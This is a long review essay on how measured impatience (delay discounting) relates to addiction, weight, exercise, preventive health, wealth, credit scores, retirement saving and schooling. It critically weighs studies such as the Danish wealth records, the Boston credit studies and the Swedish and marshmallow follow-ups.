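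Burghoorn, Roelofs and colleagues (2026), in *Intertemporal Impatience Across Mental Health in a Community Sample*, tested that proposal outside the clinic. They gave 899 Dutch adults in their thirties five hypothetical choices between €100 today and a larger sum in a year, and questionnaires on 28 aspects of mental health and behavior. Impatience had a correlation of 0.10 with nicotine use. Few participants used much nicotine (the average score was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 2), which limits how high that correlation could go. Impatience had no significant link with a combined factor for alcohol, nicotine and other drugs. Of the symptom groups, it was most closely related to a tendency to spend money instead of saving it.

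### Weight

The d of 0.43 for obesity comes from 39 studies with 10,278 people. It pools 29 case-control comparisons with 30 continuous ones, and covers choices about both money and food. The effects were larger for case-control designs, for food and for children, but Amlung, Petker and colleagues could not rule out chance for any of these differences. They found limited evidence of publication bias, but the reported effects shrank slightly over the years, which can happen when journals publish the most striking results in a new field first and the less striking ones later.

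Other reviewers consider money choices a weaker predictor of weight. Tang, Chrzanowski-Smith and colleagues, in *Relationship between monetary delay discounting and obesity*, observe that studies with monetary rewards typically report no association between discounting and obesity, while studies with food rewards do. *Unhealthy diets, obesity and time discounting* found that 19 of 25 cross-sectional studies linked steeper discounting to overweight, obesity or unhealthy diets, again with stronger results for food.

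These verdicts can be reconciled. If the true correlation between money choices and weight is 0.10, about five in six studies of 100 people will not find a statistically significant correlation. Someone who counts significant results will conclude that there is usually no correlation, while someone who pools the studies will find a small one.

Some null results come from samples too large for this explanation. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 112 studies of discounting and health, including a Japanese survey of 2,987 adults in which body mass index correlated with a measure of procrastination but not with monetary discount rates. In a large Dutch sample, people who reported saving too little or spending too much tended to weigh more, but their measured discount rates were unrelated to weight. In both surveys, self-reported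 behavior was more closely related to weight than choices between hypothetical sums were.

### Exercise

Exercise looks like an ideal case for testing discounting, because the effort comes now and most of the health benefits come years later. *Exploring the relationship between delay discounting and physical activity* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, June 2026) is the first meta-analysis of the link between the two as continuous measures. It pooled 12 usable correlations from ten reports, covering 1,782 people, and found an overall correlation of −0.155 (95% confidence interval −0.229 to −0.079). People who discount more steeply tend to exercise less, and discounting explains 2.4% of the differences in physical activity.

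The confidence interval describes the average across studies. Tan and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval of −0.367 to 0.072, the range where the true correlation in a new but similar population would probably lie. In some groups, the link may therefore be stronger than almost any correlation in the surveys, while in others impatient people may exercise as much as anyone else.

The individual results are just as mixed:

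| Participants | Number | Correlation with activity |
|---|---|---|
| College students (typical weekly exercise) | 45 | −0.41 |
| Older adults | 137 | −0.27 |
| Daily smokers | 303 | −0.25 |
| People with prediabetes (steps per minute) | about 80 | −0.22 and −0.27 |
| Internet users (moderate exercise) | 419 | −0.09 |
| Internet users (vigorous exercise) | 419 | −0.01 |
| College students (minutes of exercise a day) | 78 | 0.15 |

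The largest sample in the meta-analysis, 419 internet users, shows almost no link. The survey by Bartels and colleagues, which was not in the meta-analysis and had three times as many participants, found no link. Weighting the 12 results by number of participants gives an average of about −0.14. Including the Bartels survey would weaken it to about −0.08.

One possible reason for the difference is that small studies exaggerate correlations. With 45 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant. Tan and colleagues found no significant sign of publication bias, and their correction for missing studies moved the estimate only to −0.140. But such tests can easily miss bias with only 12 effects, and Weinsztok and colleagues did not attempt them with fewer than ten.

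The correlation also depends on which outcome is used. The 45 students reported both their typical week and their last week, and Tan and colleagues used the typical week, which gave a correlation of −0.41, compared with −0.23 for the last week. Their rule of choosing the most representative variable was sensible and did not always favor a negative result. For the 78 students, it led them to use daily exercise, which had a correlation of 0.15, rather than walking, which had a correlation of 0.06.

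Differences between the participants may matter more. Several of the stronger results come from older adults, smokers and people with prediabetes, while the internet users and the Bartels sample were broader groups. Perhaps exercise is more of a sacrifice for older people and people with health problems than for the young and fit, who more often enjoy it. This would fit the wide prediction interval, but it is a guess, because there are so few studies of each group.

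Inaccurate self-reports could also hide a real link. Eleven of the 12 correlations rely on people's own accounts of their exercise. In the prediabetes study, participants wore an accelerometer instead, and the correlation was stronger than average, at about −0.25. If the other correlations are weaker because people misremember or exaggerate how much they exercise, the average of −0.155 understates the link. However, the prediabetes study had 80 participants, and its result is compatible with a correlation anywhere from −0.03 to −0.44, so it can't establish on its own that self-reports weaken the link.

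The meta-analysis is also not fully independent of the surveys. Its 12 correlations include data from all three of Chabris and colleagues' samples, which supplied nearly a third of the participants. Tan and colleagues list a correlation of −0.077 for the Web study, but the relationship changed direction when Chabris and colleagues added their control variables.

### Checkups, vaccines and masks

Preventive care, like exercise, takes effort now for a benefit that is distant and uncertain, but the evidence that discount rates predict it is the weakest of all. Story and colleagues cite Gretchen Chapman's meta-analysis of 16 studies, which found an average correlation of 0.04 between discounting and preventive behavior, not significantly different from zero.

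There are exceptions. Chapman and a colleague offered people free flu vaccinations, and 45% of those who did not discount a delayed parking fine accepted, compared with 29% of those who did. In a study of 978 adults, the steepest discounters were less likely to have seen a dentist, had a cholesterol test or gotten a flu shot in the previous two years. Story and colleagues suggest that only the most impatient people may differ from everyone else. A correlation across the whole sample could easily miss that pattern.

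Krawiec, Mizak and colleagues (2022), in *Delay discounting of money and health outcomes, and adherence to policy guidelines*, analyzed answers that 338 Polish students gave in the winter of 2020–21. The students chose between immediate and delayed amounts of money, and between immediate and delayed days of excellent health or sickness. They also rated how well they followed the COVID-19 rules on disinfecting hands, keeping their distance and wearing masks. Neither money discounting nor health discounting predicted how well they followed any of the three rules.

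In two earlier pandemic studies, steep discounters were worse at keeping their distance, but in a third, students who discounted more steeply reported following the rules better. Krawiec and colleagues point out that their own ratings were subjective, and mention an earlier study in which steep discounters took their medicine less reliably according to pill counts but not their own reports. Masks are also an imperfect test of patience because people may wear them to protect others.

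### Starting, quitting and relapse

All the meta-analyses above compare people at one point in time. Researchers who measure discounting first can at least test whether it predicts later behavior.

Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*, used data on 1,668 young people in England, Ireland, France and Germany who completed the Monetary Choice Questionnaire at 14, 16, 18 and 22. Over this time the share who smoked daily rose from 2% to 20%. Dali and colleagues modeled how people moved between never smoking, smoking occasionally, smoking daily and having stopped. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the discount rate k was associated with a 7% higher risk of moving from never to occasional smoking. Someone one standard deviation more impatient than average had a small but real increase in risk,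 of about 11%.

Dali and colleagues draw too sharp a distinction when they conclude that discounting predicts who starts smoking but not who moves on to daily smoking. The estimated increase in risk for the move to daily smoking was 9%, slightly more than for starting. It missed statistical significance because it was less precise, with a range from 1% lower to 21% higher. In a separate analysis, steeper discounting at 14 also predicted a greater rise in the number of days on which people smoked.

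Discount rates also help, to some extent, to predict who quits smoking. Story and colleagues list several smoking cessation programs in which people with higher discount rates at the start were more likely to relapse. The participants included adolescents, heavy drinkers and women who had recently given birth. In laboratory tests, steep discounters also found it harder to go without cigarettes.

The evidence for other drugs is less consistent. Discounting of large sums predicted abstinence among adolescents in treatment for cannabis dependence, but two studies of adults found no such link. In a program that rewarded cocaine users for abstaining, discounting predicted how long they abstained when the rewards were small but not when they were large. A large enough prompt reward may keep even people with very high discount rates off the drug.

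Studies over shorter periods show a similar pattern. In one field study, researchers measured the discount rates of male social drinkers as they entered a bar, and the steeper discounters had a larger rise in blood alcohol by the time they left. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports on 97 people who answered repeated surveys on their phones. People with higher scores on the Monetary Choice Questionnaire reported tobacco use in more of the surveys, but scores had no significant link with alcohol or cannabis use.

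The experimental studies in *Unhealthy diets, obesity and time discounting* indicate that people who discount less lose more weight in diet programs.

### Does addiction make people impatient?

Smoking could cause smokers' high discount rates. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on withdrawal. Field and colleagues randomly assigned 30 smokers either to smoke as usual or to go without cigarettes for at least 13 hours (described in Story and colleagues). The deprived group discounted both money and cigarettes more steeply. Mild withdrawal has the same effect on people dependent on opioids. If a case-control study tests smokers while they are craving a cigarette, some of the difference from nonsmokers will be temporary.

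Discounting can also fall when people smoke less. In another study, smokers discounted less steeply after only five days in a program to cut down, while a control group who smoked as usual did not change. This is better evidence of such a change than the common finding that former smokers are about as patient as people who never smoked, because former smokers may have been more patient than other smokers to begin with, and so better able to quit.

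Nicotine by itself does not seem to cause smokers' steeper discounting, since giving it to nonsmokers left their choices unchanged. Craving in dependent smokers is a more likely cause. Stimulants may be different, since former cocaine users discount about as steeply as current users. This could mean that the drug does lasting damage or that unusually impatient people take it up.

In adolescents, however, Dali and colleagues found no effect of smoking on later changes in discounting, and neither did an earlier six-year study of 947 adolescents. The average discount rate in the newer study barely changed while daily smoking increased tenfold. But its estimates of smoking's effect were very imprecise, and most of the daily smokers smoked fewer than ten cigarettes a day. A fall in discounting as the participants grew up might also have hidden a rise among the smokers. The study is therefore better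 evidence that impatience comes before smoking than that smoking has no effect on impatience.

Story and colleagues conclude that a fairly stable trait makes some people more likely to start and to relapse, and that addiction raises their discount rates further. Both effects would widen the gap between addicts and controls, which is one more reason to expect a larger difference in those comparisons than in a survey of mostly healthy people.

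Illness can also distort measured discount rates. In a South African survey, people in average health had lower discount rates than both the very healthy and the very sick. The researchers suggested that the sick needed money quickly to pay for medical care. Whether a study linked impatience to bad health or to good health would therefore depend on which of these groups it compared.

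## Saving, wealth and credit in financial records

Most of the surveys and health studies relied on self-reported behavior. People's reports about money are often very inaccurate. *Impatience and Credit Behavior* (Meier and Sprenger, 2007) cites evidence that Americans typically report only about a third of the debt they owe. Tax registers, credit reports and pension accounts don't depend on memory or on the wish to look prudent. They also cover many years, so researchers can compare someone's choices in an experiment with their wealth ten years earlier, or with whether they quit their job six months later.

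Financial records are also incomplete. The Danish wealth registers, for example, omit loans between private persons, and a poor American's credit report may not show debts to a pawnbroker, a landlord or a cousin. But these gaps don't depend on how people like to describe themselves, so they are unlikely to create a false link with patience.

### Patience and wealth in Denmark

Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, linked people's choices made for real money in an experiment to Danish wealth records. Danish banks, mortgage lenders and employers report directly to the tax authorities, so researchers can see each person's income, assets and debts at the end of every year. Epper and colleagues invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at age seven. In February 2015, 3,620 of them (13%) completed the experiment online.

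In the task, a convex time budget, participants divided ten blocks worth about $4 each between two dates. In one question, each block was worth 100 points in 8 weeks or 105 points in 16 weeks, so a person who postponed six blocks would receive 400 points at the first date and 630 at the second. At the end, participants spun a wheel on the screen to select which choice would be paid, and the money went directly to their bank accounts.

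Epper and colleagues measured patience as the average share of blocks a person postponed in the five questions about 8 and 16 weeks. Depending on the question, waiting eight weeks earned 5% to 25% interest, far more than any savings account pays. But the least patient third of participants still postponed half of their blocks or fewer. Nineteen percent postponed every block in all five questions, so the task could not measure differences in patience among them.

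They then ranked each participant by wealth against others born in the same year. In every year from 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked about 6 to 7 percentiles higher on average than the least patient third, with the middle third in between. The gap between the most and least educated thirds was similar, at 7 to 8 percentiles, while the gap between people whose parents were in the top and bottom thirds by wealth was 15.

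The difference in wealth between someone who postponed nothing and someone who postponed everything was 215,000 Danish kroner (about $33,000), or nearly half the sample's median wealth. The difference was almost zero among the poorest tenth and about three times its average at the 95th percentile of wealth.

Because so many people refused the invitation, the participants could be unrepresentative. They were slightly better educated than other Danes of their age, and their median wealth was 6% higher. Epper and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the population and got much the same results, though reweighting can correct only for characteristics recorded in the registers.

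### A large gap and a small correlation

Epper and colleagues call the association between patience and wealth "large". Yet patience by itself explains only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, well within the range of the survey results. Both are accurate descriptions of different aspects of the same data.

The gap of 6 to 7 percentiles is a difference between averages, and people in each group are spread across almost the whole wealth distribution. A randomly chosen person from the most patient third would be wealthier than a randomly chosen person from the least patient third about 56% or 57% of the time.

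The $33,000 difference is large partly because it compares the two ends of the patience scale. A more typical comparison is between people whose discount rates are one standard deviation apart, and their wealth differs by about $6,000 to $7,000 on average, or 8% to 10% of the median. That difference explains very little of the variation in wealth among participants. One in twenty had debts exceeding their assets by at least $52,000, and one in twenty had a net worth of at least $369,000.

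The comparison with education is fair, but education, like patience, was a weak predictor of wealth rank in this sample. Epper and colleagues describe patience as half as powerful as parental wealth. That is true of the gap in percentiles, but a link half as strong explains only about a quarter as much of the variation.

The result still matters to economists who study inequality. Their models often assume that everyone is equally patient, and a difference of $33,000 between the ends of the scale is a good reason to drop that assumption.

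### Does patience make people wealthier?

The standard economic theory of saving predicts that patient people will have more wealth than impatient people with the same income and inheritance. In this theory, people decide how to spread their lifetime income over the years they expect to live. Impatient people spend more while they are young, so they have less wealth at every later age. Patient people don't necessarily save more in every year, because a patient retiree has more money left and may well spend more than an impatient one.

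Patient people could also be wealthier for reasons that have nothing to do with how much they save. They may stay in school longer and earn more, for instance, or have richer parents. Epper and colleagues therefore controlled for 70 variables, including education, income, income growth, school grades, wealth at 18, parental wealth and aversion to risk. The table shows how many wealth percentiles separate the lowest and highest possible patience scores as the controls and the sample change:

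| Controls | Sample | People | Difference in wealth percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 3,620 | 11.4 |
| Education | Everyone | 3,620 | 9.6 |
| All 70 | Everyone | 3,552 | 8.5 |
| All 70 | Less than a month's income in liquid assets | 1,353 | −1.4 |
| All 70 | More than a month's income in liquid assets | 2,157 | 11.1 |
| All 70, plus interest rates and stock investments | More than a month's income in liquid assets | 2,157 | 7.7 |

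About three quarters of the original difference remained after all 70 controls, which Epper and colleagues take as a sign that saving explains much of the link between patience and wealth. They also found that the wealth gap in kroner grew gradually between the ages of 18 and 40, as expected if patient people save a little more each year. However, the gap in ranks already existed in 2001, when the participants were 18 to 28 and had had little time to save. This is compatible with the saving explanation because small sums can move a young person far up the ranking, but differences that existed before any saving could also have contributed.

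The link between impatience and wealth disappeared among people with less than a month's income in cash and other liquid assets. In theory, very impatient people would keep borrowing to spend, but lenders eventually stop them. Two people at that limit will have about equally little wealth even if one is more impatient. Consistent with this, impatient participants were more likely to be short of liquid assets in every year from 2001 to 2015.

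At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. Liquid assets are part of wealth, so selecting people with few of them narrows the range of wealth within the group, which weakens the link. The answers of people who are short of cash may also reflect their need for money more than their patience.

Wealth could also affect patience, since someone with savings can more easily wait eight weeks for a payment. To test this, Epper and colleagues used a 1973 survey in which 2,548 Danes aged 18 to 21 chose between three jobs. One paid an average salary from the start, another a low salary for two years and a high one later, and the third a very low salary for four years and then a very high one. The researchers treated the third job as the most patient choice. Some participants in the 2015 experiment answered the same question, and their answers correlated strongly with their paid choices.

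About three decades after the survey, those who had picked the third job ranked 7 to 8 percentiles higher in wealth than those who had picked the first. Their later wealth can't have influenced an answer they gave at 20. But controlling for education, income, early wealth and family situation reduced the difference from 7.7 to 3.2 percentiles, a much bigger drop than in the main sample. Part of the drop may be due to the job question, because a person may choose the steep career out of ambition as well as patience. However, the earliest wealth records for this group are from 1983, when they were about 30, so controlling for early wealth also removes the effect of any saving they had already done.

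In the published article, Epper and colleagues call their evidence on saving only suggestive. That is a better description than the one in *Patient people are wealthier* (2019), where the University of Copenhagen research center behind the study announced that the results "establish a causal relationship from patience to wealth inequality". Nobody can randomly assign patience, and a trait missing from the 70 controls, such as conscientiousness, could make people both save more and choose later payments. The 1973 survey does not rule out this explanation, although it does rule out another.

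### Credit card debt and credit scores

Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger studied borrowing in a much poorer group. For their 2007 paper, they recruited 155 people waiting for free tax help in Dorchester, a neighborhood of Boston. The participants had an average disposable income of about $17,400 a year and let the researchers see their tax returns and credit reports.

In the money choice task, participants chose between $80 later and a smaller amount sooner. The two payment dates were today and in one month, today and in six months, or in six and seven months. These different time frames let Meier and Sprenger estimate present bias (β) separately from steady discounting (δ). A lottery decided which choices Meier and Sprenger would pay, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston guaranteed the payments.

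People with more present bias (a lower β) owed more on their credit cards. A β that was 1% lower went with a balance about 11% higher, or roughly $120 more for someone with the average balance of $1,160. Steady discounting (δ) had no significant link with these balances, but a δ that was 1% lower went with about 16% more debt in default. Present bias had no significant link with the amount in default.

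Meier and Sprenger suggest that lenders advertise borrowing by appealing to the desire for immediate pleasure, whereas nobody advertises defaulting. People may therefore borrow on impulse but decide more calmly whether to repay. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the results come from only 138 people. When Meier and Sprenger obtained new credit reports a year later, steady discounting still predicted defaults, but present bias no longer significantly predicted card balances.

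Meier and Sprenger (2010) returned to card debt in *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing*, again matching paid choices to credit reports and tax returns. Present-biased people were more likely to have credit card debt and had significantly more of it, even after controls for income, demographics and available credit. This supports the earlier finding about borrowing and fits the surveys, in which paying the card in full had one of the strongest links with patience.

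A FICO score summarizes a person's credit history as a number from 300 to 850, with higher scores for people who seem more likely to repay. In the 2007 sample, 105 people had a score and gave consistent answers. Their discount factors explained 7% of the variation in scores, a correlation of about 0.26. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.43.

In *Time Discounting Predicts Creditworthiness*, Meier and Sprenger (2011) repeated the test on a larger sample and again found that steady discounting predicted credit scores better than present bias did. According to Columbia Business School's *Study Reveals an Association Between Impatience and Lower Credit Scores* (2011), the 437 participants were low- and moderate-income people at a Boston center that offered tax help, and the most patient had credit scores about 30 points higher than the least patient. Scores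 in the 2007 sample had a standard deviation of 83 points. If the spread was similar here, the gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation, which suggests a correlation of about 0.2 at most.

A 30-point difference in credit scores can still matter to borrowers. Lenders often treat borrowers with scores below 620 as subprime and charge them much higher interest rates, and the impatient participants fell below that cutoff. When a group's scores cluster near the cutoff, a modest difference can move many people across it.

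Steady discounting may not always be the better predictor of credit scores. *Predictors and Implications of Personal Finance Management* (Gyurovski, 2017) used the same kind of choices in an online survey and found a correlation of 0.33 between average patience and FICO scores. The correlation was 0.16 for the measure of present bias and 0.12 for the measure of steady discounting, which came from choices between six and seven months. These two measures are hard to separate because both depend on the answers about the later month. Gyurovski calculated present bias by dividing a person's discount factor for the coming month by their discount factor for the month that starts in six months. Someone who carelessly answers the questions about the later month too impatiently will therefore appear to discount steeply and to have little present bias. Such errors probably contributed to the correlation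 of −0.59 between the two measures.

### Trainee truck drivers

In *Which Measures of Time Preference Best Predict Outcomes?* (2011), Burks, Carpenter and colleagues tested four measures of patience on the same 1,069 trainees at a large trucking company in the American Midwest. Of the trainees they asked, 91% took part, so selection is much less of a problem than in the Danish sample.

Burks and colleagues estimated two of the measures, β and δ, from 28 choices between $80 later and $45 to $75 sooner. The longest wait was 28 days, and two people in each session were paid for one of their choices. The third measure was a task modeled on the marshmallow test for children. Trainees could earn $5 by sitting at a computer doing nothing for ten minutes, or click a red button up to three times to shorten the wait, losing $1 per click. Three quarters never clicked. For the fourth measure, trainees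 rated themselves on six items about habits such as fidgeting, forgetting appointments and putting off difficult tasks.

The company supplied most of the outcomes, and only height and weight came from the trainees themselves. It had credit scores because trainees were in effect borrowing the cost of their training. Anyone who left within a year owed the company between $3,500 and $5,000. Two thirds left anyway, including 11% who didn't finish the training. One in ten eventually went absent without leave, many by abandoning the truck. The trainees' motel reservations showed who smoked.

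The table shows what happened when Burks and colleagues put all four measures into one regression together with age, education, cognitive ability and other controls. Each number is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in β (less present bias) or δ (more patience):

| Outcome | β | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | not significant | 0.12 |
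| Smoking | about −0.10 | about −0.10 |
| Not finishing the training | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Going absent without leave | not significant | −0.10 |
| Leaving within 12 months for any reason | −0.07 (borderline) | not significant |
| Body mass index | not significant | not significant |

The self-rating predicted only who would fail to finish the training, and the number of clicks on the red button predicted none of the six outcomes. Of the 24 possible links between the four measures and six outcomes, seven were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. Six of the seven involved β or δ. The self-rating may have been at a slight disadvantage because its questions are mostly about disorganization and restlessness, and a person who loses track of appointments can still be willing to wait for money.

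In the trucking sample, as in Boston, steady discounting predicted credit scores but present bias did not. The sample of a thousand people makes that pattern more believable, but the effect is small, since a coefficient of 0.12 corresponds to roughly 1.5% of the variation in credit scores. Age was about twice as strongly linked to credit scores, and a test of abstract reasoning predicted who would leave the company better than any measure of patience.

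The job outcomes are unusual because they all came after the choices, so this is prediction in the ordinary sense. Burks and colleagues argue that this timing and their many controls allow more confidence that impatience causes people to leave. Quitting cannot have influenced answers that the trainees gave months earlier, but family troubles or urgent bills might lead a trainee both to take the early money and to quit.

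### Retirement accounts

Saving for retirement involves the longest delay of any common financial decision, so it should depend on patience more than most such decisions do. *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, based on a broad survey of Americans, reports that present bias and steady discounting both predicted retirement savings after controlling for IQ, financial literacy and demographics. Exponential-growth bias, the tendency to overlook compound interest, also predicted savings. At 7% a year, $100 grows to about $761 in 30 years, but a person who forgets that interest also earns interest would expect only $310.

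In *Mechanisms Behind Retirement Saving Behavior*, Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018) measured savings using records from employers' retirement plans instead of survey answers. Present bias helped explain why some employees never made an active choice about their contributions, didn't save enough to get the full employer match, and missed out on tax advantages. Limited financial literacy and exponential-growth bias also seemed to contribute.

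Present bias could explain why employees stick with the default in a savings plan. Filling in the forms is a nuisance today and the benefit is decades away, so a present-biased employee keeps planning to do it next month. Employees who procrastinate like this save nothing if they have to sign up, but keep saving if their employer enrolls them automatically. The correlation between present bias and savings could therefore be strong at one company and absent at another, even if the employees were equally patient.

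In the Danish study, by contrast, present bias had no significant link with wealth. Epper and colleagues warn that their task was poorly suited to measuring present bias. About as many participants were more patient in the short run as were more patient in the long run, and the researchers suspect that many of these differences were mistakes rather than real preferences.

Goossens, Knoef and Ponds (2022), in *Can Estimated Risk and Time Preferences Explain Real-life Financial Choices?*, asked more than 1,000 members of a Dutch pension fund about delays of up to ten years and estimated each person's present bias (β), discount rate and utility curvature together. The average β was 0.84, but the annual discount rate was only 1.1%. The Danish choices over a few weeks implied 39% to 51%, which again suggests that the average rate depends heavily on the method.

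Goossens and colleagues then compared these estimates with the retirement decisions in the fund's records. The estimates could explain the actual decisions of up to 82% of participants, if losses equivalent to 2% of yearly spending or less were treated as too small to matter. This is encouraging, but it can't be compared with a correlation. If a person's retirement options are all worth about the same to them, many different discount rates would pass the test. Judging predictive power requires knowing how much better the individual estimates perform than assigning everyone the average preferences.

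### Are the links stronger in records?

If misreporting were the main reason for the weak correlations in surveys, the links should become clearly stronger once researchers use records. They don't:

| Behavior | Self-reported | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.24 (Bartels and colleagues) | 0.11 (Epper and colleagues) |
| Credit | 0.31 for paying the card in full (Bartels and colleagues) | about 0.26 for credit scores (Meier and Sprenger); 0.12 after controls (Burks and colleagues) |
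| Smoking | 0.12 (Bartels and colleagues) | about 0.10 after controls (Burks and colleagues) |

The comparison is rough, since the rows mix countries, tasks and statistics, and Burks and colleagues treat β and δ separately. The Danish figure is also based only on comparisons between people born in the same year, while the American survey covered adults of all ages. If older people tend to be both wealthier and more patient, that alone would raise the American correlation. Smoking is the fairest comparison, because smoking status means much the same in a survey and on a motel booking. The two results for smoking are nearly identical.

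The errors in self-reports that weaken correlations and those that inflate them may roughly cancel out, or both may be small. Recorded outcomes also depend on more than patience. House prices affect wealth, and a layoff or a hospital bill can ruin the credit score of someone who has always paid on time. Better data on wealth or debt also do not reduce errors in the discount rate itself, which Epper and colleagues estimated from five questions.

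## Long follow-ups and attempts to change patience

Most of the surveys and financial studies measured patience in adults who had long since finished school and formed their habits, so it is hard to tell whether the patience came first. Horn and Kiss (2020), in *Time preferences and their life outcome correlates*, asked about 1,000 Hungarian adults to choose between 10,000 forints (about $33) today and larger sums in a month. Patient people were less likely to have left school without the final exam, but Horn and Kiss point out that schooling may have made them patient. Golsteyn, Grönqvist and Lindahl (2013), in *Time preferences and lifetime outcomes*, describe a Mexican study that gives some evidence for this effect. Students whom a college had admitted at random were more patient than the control group.

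One way around this problem is to measure patience first and wait for the outcome, as with the Danish job survey of 1973. Something else, such as intelligence, could still have influenced both patience and the outcome. Even the order of events is unclear for outcomes like school grades, because a 13-year-old who is doing badly at school was probably already doing badly at 12.

The other way is to try to change patience, using a lottery to decide who receives lessons in it. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so any later difference in their saving should come from the lessons. That difference may not come from patience, though, if the lessons also taught something else that affects saving.

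### One question at age 13

In 1966, 13-year-olds at nearly all schools in Stockholm county spent a school day on questionnaires and a test of spatial ability. One question asked whether they would choose 900 kronor now or 9,000 kronor in five years (about $130 or $1,300, in 2012 prices). They could answer "certainly" or "probably" for either sum, or say that they could not choose. Golsteyn and colleagues linked the answers of 11,907 children to official records that followed them into their late forties. Only 9% of pupils were absent that day, which left far less room for selection bias than in the Danish wealth study.

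Waiting five years for the 9,000 kronor earns 58% a year, and only 13% of the children preferred the 900. Under the hyperbolic formula, 900 = 9,000 / (1 + 1,826k), anyone with a k above about 0.005 per day should take the 900. The typical American adult in the samples of Chabris and colleagues had a k of 0.006 or 0.007, so many more children would be expected to take it. Swedish children may have been unusually patient, but more likely, rates measured with small sums and waits of a few months don't apply to five-year waits. The question therefore mostly separates a small group of very impatient children from everyone else.

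The table compares children who said they would probably or certainly wait with all the others. The first column of results controls for sex, month of birth, and parents' education, income and age:

| Outcome | Difference for children who would wait | Also controlling for ability | Also controlling for ability and education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings at ages 37 to 48 | 7.1% higher | 5.1% | 1.2% |
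| Disposable income at ages 37 to 48 | 4.5% higher | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Days unemployed per year | 1.7 fewer | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Obese at military enlistment (men) | 1.5 points less likely | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Died by age 50 | 0.9 points less likely | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The children who would wait also had grades 0.21 standard deviations higher at the end of compulsory school and were 5.3 percentage points more likely to complete college. Overall, 19% of the cohort completed college.

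Golsteyn and colleagues conclude that patient children do better in life largely because they get more schooling, since most of the later differences nearly vanish after controlling for education. That is plausible, but anything that makes children both succeed at school and choose the larger sum would produce the same pattern. They write that ability does not explain the results, yet controlling for it reduced the difference in earnings by more than a quarter, and the test measured only spatial ability. They also compared twins, who share a family and many genes, but with only 117 pairs the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

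The gap in grades is similar in size to the gap between girls and boys, but it corresponds to a small correlation. Without the controls for parents, the gap was 0.25 standard deviations, which converts to a correlation of about 0.12 if the two groups were the same size and less if they were not. The same conversion gives a correlation of at most 0.03 for earnings at age 27.

Much of the difference also comes from one end of the scale. Compared with children who would certainly take the 900 kronor, those who would probably take it had grades 0.28 standard deviations higher, and those who would certainly wait had grades 0.38 higher. So nearly three quarters of the gap between the two extremes is between two groups that both preferred the smaller sum. A child who is certain they would turn down ten times the money may be extremely impatient, but may also distrust the offer or not be taking the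 survey seriously.

Golsteyn and colleagues checked their results with a second measure of patience, built from other questions in the survey. This measure also predicted grades and earnings in middle age, though more weakly. It had no significant link with obesity, early death or time on welfare.

### Paid choices and later schooling

Other researchers have given children choices between real rewards and then followed them through school. *Time preferences and lifetime outcomes* reports that among 880 American children aged 13 to 15, a discount rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 14% more disciplinary referrals in the following school year. *Children's patience and school-track choices several years later* (2023) reports that paid choices by 493 primary-school children predicted which of them chose an academic track at least three years later.

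*Economic preferences predict higher-education choices* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, and comes from several members of the team that linked patience to wealth in Denmark. The researchers recruited Danes aged 18 and 19 in 2018, shortly before most of them finished school, and gave them 16 questions like those in the wealth study. They then looked up the first program each person applied to. The final sample was 3,132 people and 76 programs, including four categories for people who did not go beyond upper secondary school. Danish universities charge no tuition and all students get a government stipend, so a shortage of cash should affect these decisions less than in most countries.

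Patient people applied to longer programs and to programs with faster earnings growth. The growth figures describe past graduates, born between 1975 and 1980, because the participants have not yet had time to build careers. For example, economics takes five years and its graduates' earnings grew by 11.5% a year, while physiotherapy takes three years and its graduates' earnings grew by 6.3% a year.

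Epper and colleagues report that 10 percentiles more patience goes with almost one and a half more years of education. This figure compares programs, using the average patience of everyone who applied to each one. In the individual data, which they present in an appendix, someone 10 percentiles more patient applies to a program that is only about 0.055 years (20 days) longer.

Both figures can be right because most differences in patience are between people who apply to the same program. Averaging removes those differences but leaves the differences in program length, which makes the slope steeper:

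slope across programs = slope across people / share of the variance in patience that lies between programs

The slope across programs is about 25 times the slope across people, so differences between programs account for only about 4% of the variance in patience. A gap of 10 percentiles is therefore small between two people but unusually large between two programs' averages.

The correlations for individuals are in line with the surveys:

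| Predictor | Program length | Earnings growth of past graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| School grades | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Epper and colleagues also write that patience has a quarter of the predictive power of grades for program length, but this figure again refers to program averages. For individuals, with the full set of controls, it is about 7%, and patience is no longer a statistically significant predictor. The link with earnings growth remains significant, at about 9% of the strength of grades. The margins of error for the program averages are probably also too narrow, because the calculation counts 3,132 applicants as separate observations when there are only 76 programs to compare.

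### The marshmallow test

The best-known follow-up studies of patience used treats rather than money. The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues left four-year-olds alone with a treat and promised them a larger one if they could wait. About ten years later, the children who had waited longest scored highest on achievement tests. One of these follow-ups included only 95 children, and Mischel's team warned against generalizing from it before others had repeated the test with different groups.

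*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) used data from a large American study of child development, focusing on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each additional minute a child waited for a larger treat at age four was associated with an achievement score about 0.1 standard deviations higher at 15. The correlation was half as large as in the original studies, and controlling for family background, the home environment and the child's early abilities reduced it by two thirds.

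The procedure may explain part of the drop from the original correlation. Collins points out in *The marshmallow test held up OK* that children in the new study had to wait at most 7 minutes, compared with 15 to 20 in the original. Many waited the full time, so the test could not measure differences among them. But Collins also notes that most of the predictive power came from the first 20 seconds. As with the Swedish question, the useful information seems to be in the most impatient responses, here those of children who could hardly wait at all.

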